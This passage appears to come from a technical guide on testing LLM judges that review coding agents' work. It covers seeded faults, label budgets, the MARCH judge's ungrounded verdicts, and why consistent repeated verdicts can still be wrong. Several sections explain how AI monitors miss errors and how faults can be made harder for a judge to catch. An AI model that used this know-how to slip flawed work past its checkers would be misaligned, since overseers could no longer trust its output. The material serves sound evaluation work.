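The fixed set in the last row can reveal that a provider has altered the judge's model. Detecting a change in the worker requires current states, because the fixed set contains only old work. A sudden shift in the accepted share or in the number of rounds is a warning sign that requires no labels, though it doesn't show what has changed.

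Longer runs belong in the table because judges may make more mistakes on them. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing tasks in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs probably differ from short ones in other ways too, so length may not be the only cause.

The judge's verdicts only slightly reduce the number of labels needed for a new measurement. In Li's simulations with 80 labelled tasks, the interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with the verdicts added. If the two versions' results differ on a quarter of the tasks in a pool of 300, a team would need about 217 labelled tasks to detect a 5-point difference without a judge, and about 202 with a fairly informative one.

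A team should also fix the number of labels in advance. If it recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every new case and stops when the result looks good, the interval is no longer reliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 cases. The ordinary interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the series. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

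### Seeded faults

A team can also test the judge on work it has made wrong on purpose. It takes solutions it knows are right, removes a filter or breaks a join, runs the changed code, and counts how many of the results the judge passes. It also gives the judge the unchanged solutions and counts how many it wrongly rejects. For Kestrel Books, the team could build these cases from the correct code from round 3.

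| Change to the correct code | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|
| None | €42,600 | The judge should pass it |
| Count refused payments as completed | €45,300 | Seeded fault |
| Filter for "refunded" instead of "refund" | €44,100 | Seeded fault |
| Add refunds instead of subtracting them | €45,600 | Seeded fault |
| Sort the payments before adding them up | €42,600 | Not a fault |

The last row shows why someone has to check each change. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) lists four kinds of harmless changes: cosmetic edits, a different procedure with the same result, errors that only affect inputs the task rules out, and edits to code that never runs. If a harmless change stays in the test, the judge's correct acceptance of it counts as an error. Comparing the output before and after each change will catch most of the harmless ones.

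Seeded faults tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this on code for hardware designs, with twelve models as reviewers. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 seeded ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct designs about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%).

One likely reason is that a seeded fault often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. Seeded faults are also simpler and more uniform. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written errors were mostly single, clear-cut mistakes in a condition or a boundary value. Real students' errors were more varied, and 28.3% of the students' programs fell outside the study's named categories.

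In a coding agent, the plan can also reveal a seeded fault. If the plan still includes the step "subtract refunds" but the code no longer does it, the judge only has to notice the mismatch. A worker that misunderstood net sales would make the same mistake in both the plan and the code. Whoever seeds the fault should therefore change the plan to match the faulty code in some cases. *SWE-ABS* describes another way to make seeded faults harder to detect, which is to keep only faulty patches that still pass the project's original tests.

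A judge that accepts many seeded faults is not ready for use, but one that catches them all may still miss natural mistakes. Wrong answers reported by users are a good source of natural mistakes. They show which kinds the judge misses, but not how often it misses them, because the judge has already accepted most of the reported answers.

Unfinished states are even easier to produce. A team can take a run that ended with a correct answer, remove the last step of the plan and its code, and run the rest. The result is usually insufficient, but an expert should still briefly check each one because the removed step may have changed only the format.

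### Two measurements that need no labels

Some judges have no real basis for their verdicts, and their logs can reveal this. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, state two conditions that a judge's evidence must meet:

- It must be independent of the answer under review. Otherwise the judge rereads the answer and agrees with it.
- It must differ between right and wrong answers. Evidence that is identical for both can be perfectly reliable and still tell the judge nothing.

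Aly and colleagues tested MARCH, a published method that divides the judging among three agents. The first forms an opinion about a solution, the second splits this opinion into separate claims, and the third checks each claim without seeing the first agent's reasoning. MARCH was designed for answers based on retrieved documents, which usually meet the second condition automatically. Aly and colleagues applied it to pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug, and the program with more confirmed claims was judged to be the correct one.

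The method ran without error messages but declared the two programs equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons. Two measurements from its logs help explain why. In 76.6% of comparisons, it asked identical questions about both programs, so the answers could not distinguish them. The checking agent also agreed with 80.7% of the claims it received.

The first measurement led to a simple gate: if the questions about the two programs are identical, the system withholds its verdict before the third agent starts. The gate raised accuracy from 20.7% on all comparisons to 36.9% on the roughly half that the system still answered. These figures imply that MARCH had been right in only about 4% of the comparisons where the gate withheld a verdict. Aly and colleagues do not explain why the gate withheld verdicts in only about half of the comparisons when 76.6% had identical questions.

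MARCH was still a poor judge with the gate. The same model, asked directly for a verdict, answered every comparison and was right in 73.4% of them. On the hardest problems it was right in 45.1%, compared with 28.9% for MARCH with the gate. Splitting a judgment into many small checks can make it worse, and signs of this can appear in the logs before anyone has labelled any cases.

A judge in a loop sees only one state at a time, so it has no second answer for comparison. To test whether its checks can detect a fault, a team can seed one in correct work, run the judge on the correct and damaged versions separately, and compare the checks and their results. Suppose the two versions give totals of €42,600 and €44,100. The check "Does the output give one total in euros?" has the same result for both, while "Does the refund status in the code occur in the table?" has a different result for each.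 If all the judge's checks give the same results for both versions, they can't tell the versions apart, and its verdict on this fault is a guess.

The second measurement is harder to interpret. Most claims about a nearly correct program are true, so even a good judge will agree often. But it should agree less often when it moves from the correct version to the damaged one. If its rate of agreement stays the same, the judge is probably repeating what it has read.

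### Why consistent verdicts can still be wrong

Running the judge several times on the same state can show, without labels, that it makes mistakes, but not that it is accurate. If two verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, so if two runs agree on a share r of the states, the judge's average error rate is at least (1 − r) / 2. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a judge that always answers "sufficient" agrees with itself every time, however many of its verdicts are wrong.

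In Li's data, when the three judges saw the same patches again, they repeated their verdict in 86% to 92% of cases, which implies an error rate of at least 4% to 7%. Their median false acceptance rates were much higher, between 40% and 66%. The judges repeated their mistakes because they had the same input and the same blind spots each time.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the main set of 150 answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten repeated verdicts were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, according to the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, which also applies to repeated verdicts. Ten more verdicts from the most consistent judges would have added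 almost no information.

This correlation also undermines statistical methods that estimate error rates from repeated verdicts alone. A standard method assumes the verdicts are independent, so it treats consistent verdicts as accurate. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's settings, typically by 31 percentage points. A version that allowed for the correlation did better but still had a median error of 13 points.

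Even a few labels helped more. For the judges that were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones, labelling 5% of the answers cut the error in the estimated share of right answers from 28.6 to 3.0 points. Zhang and Martinez chose labelled answers with about the same mix of right and wrong as the whole set, so a random sample would have helped somewhat less. The labels did not help these judges tell which of the remaining answers were right.
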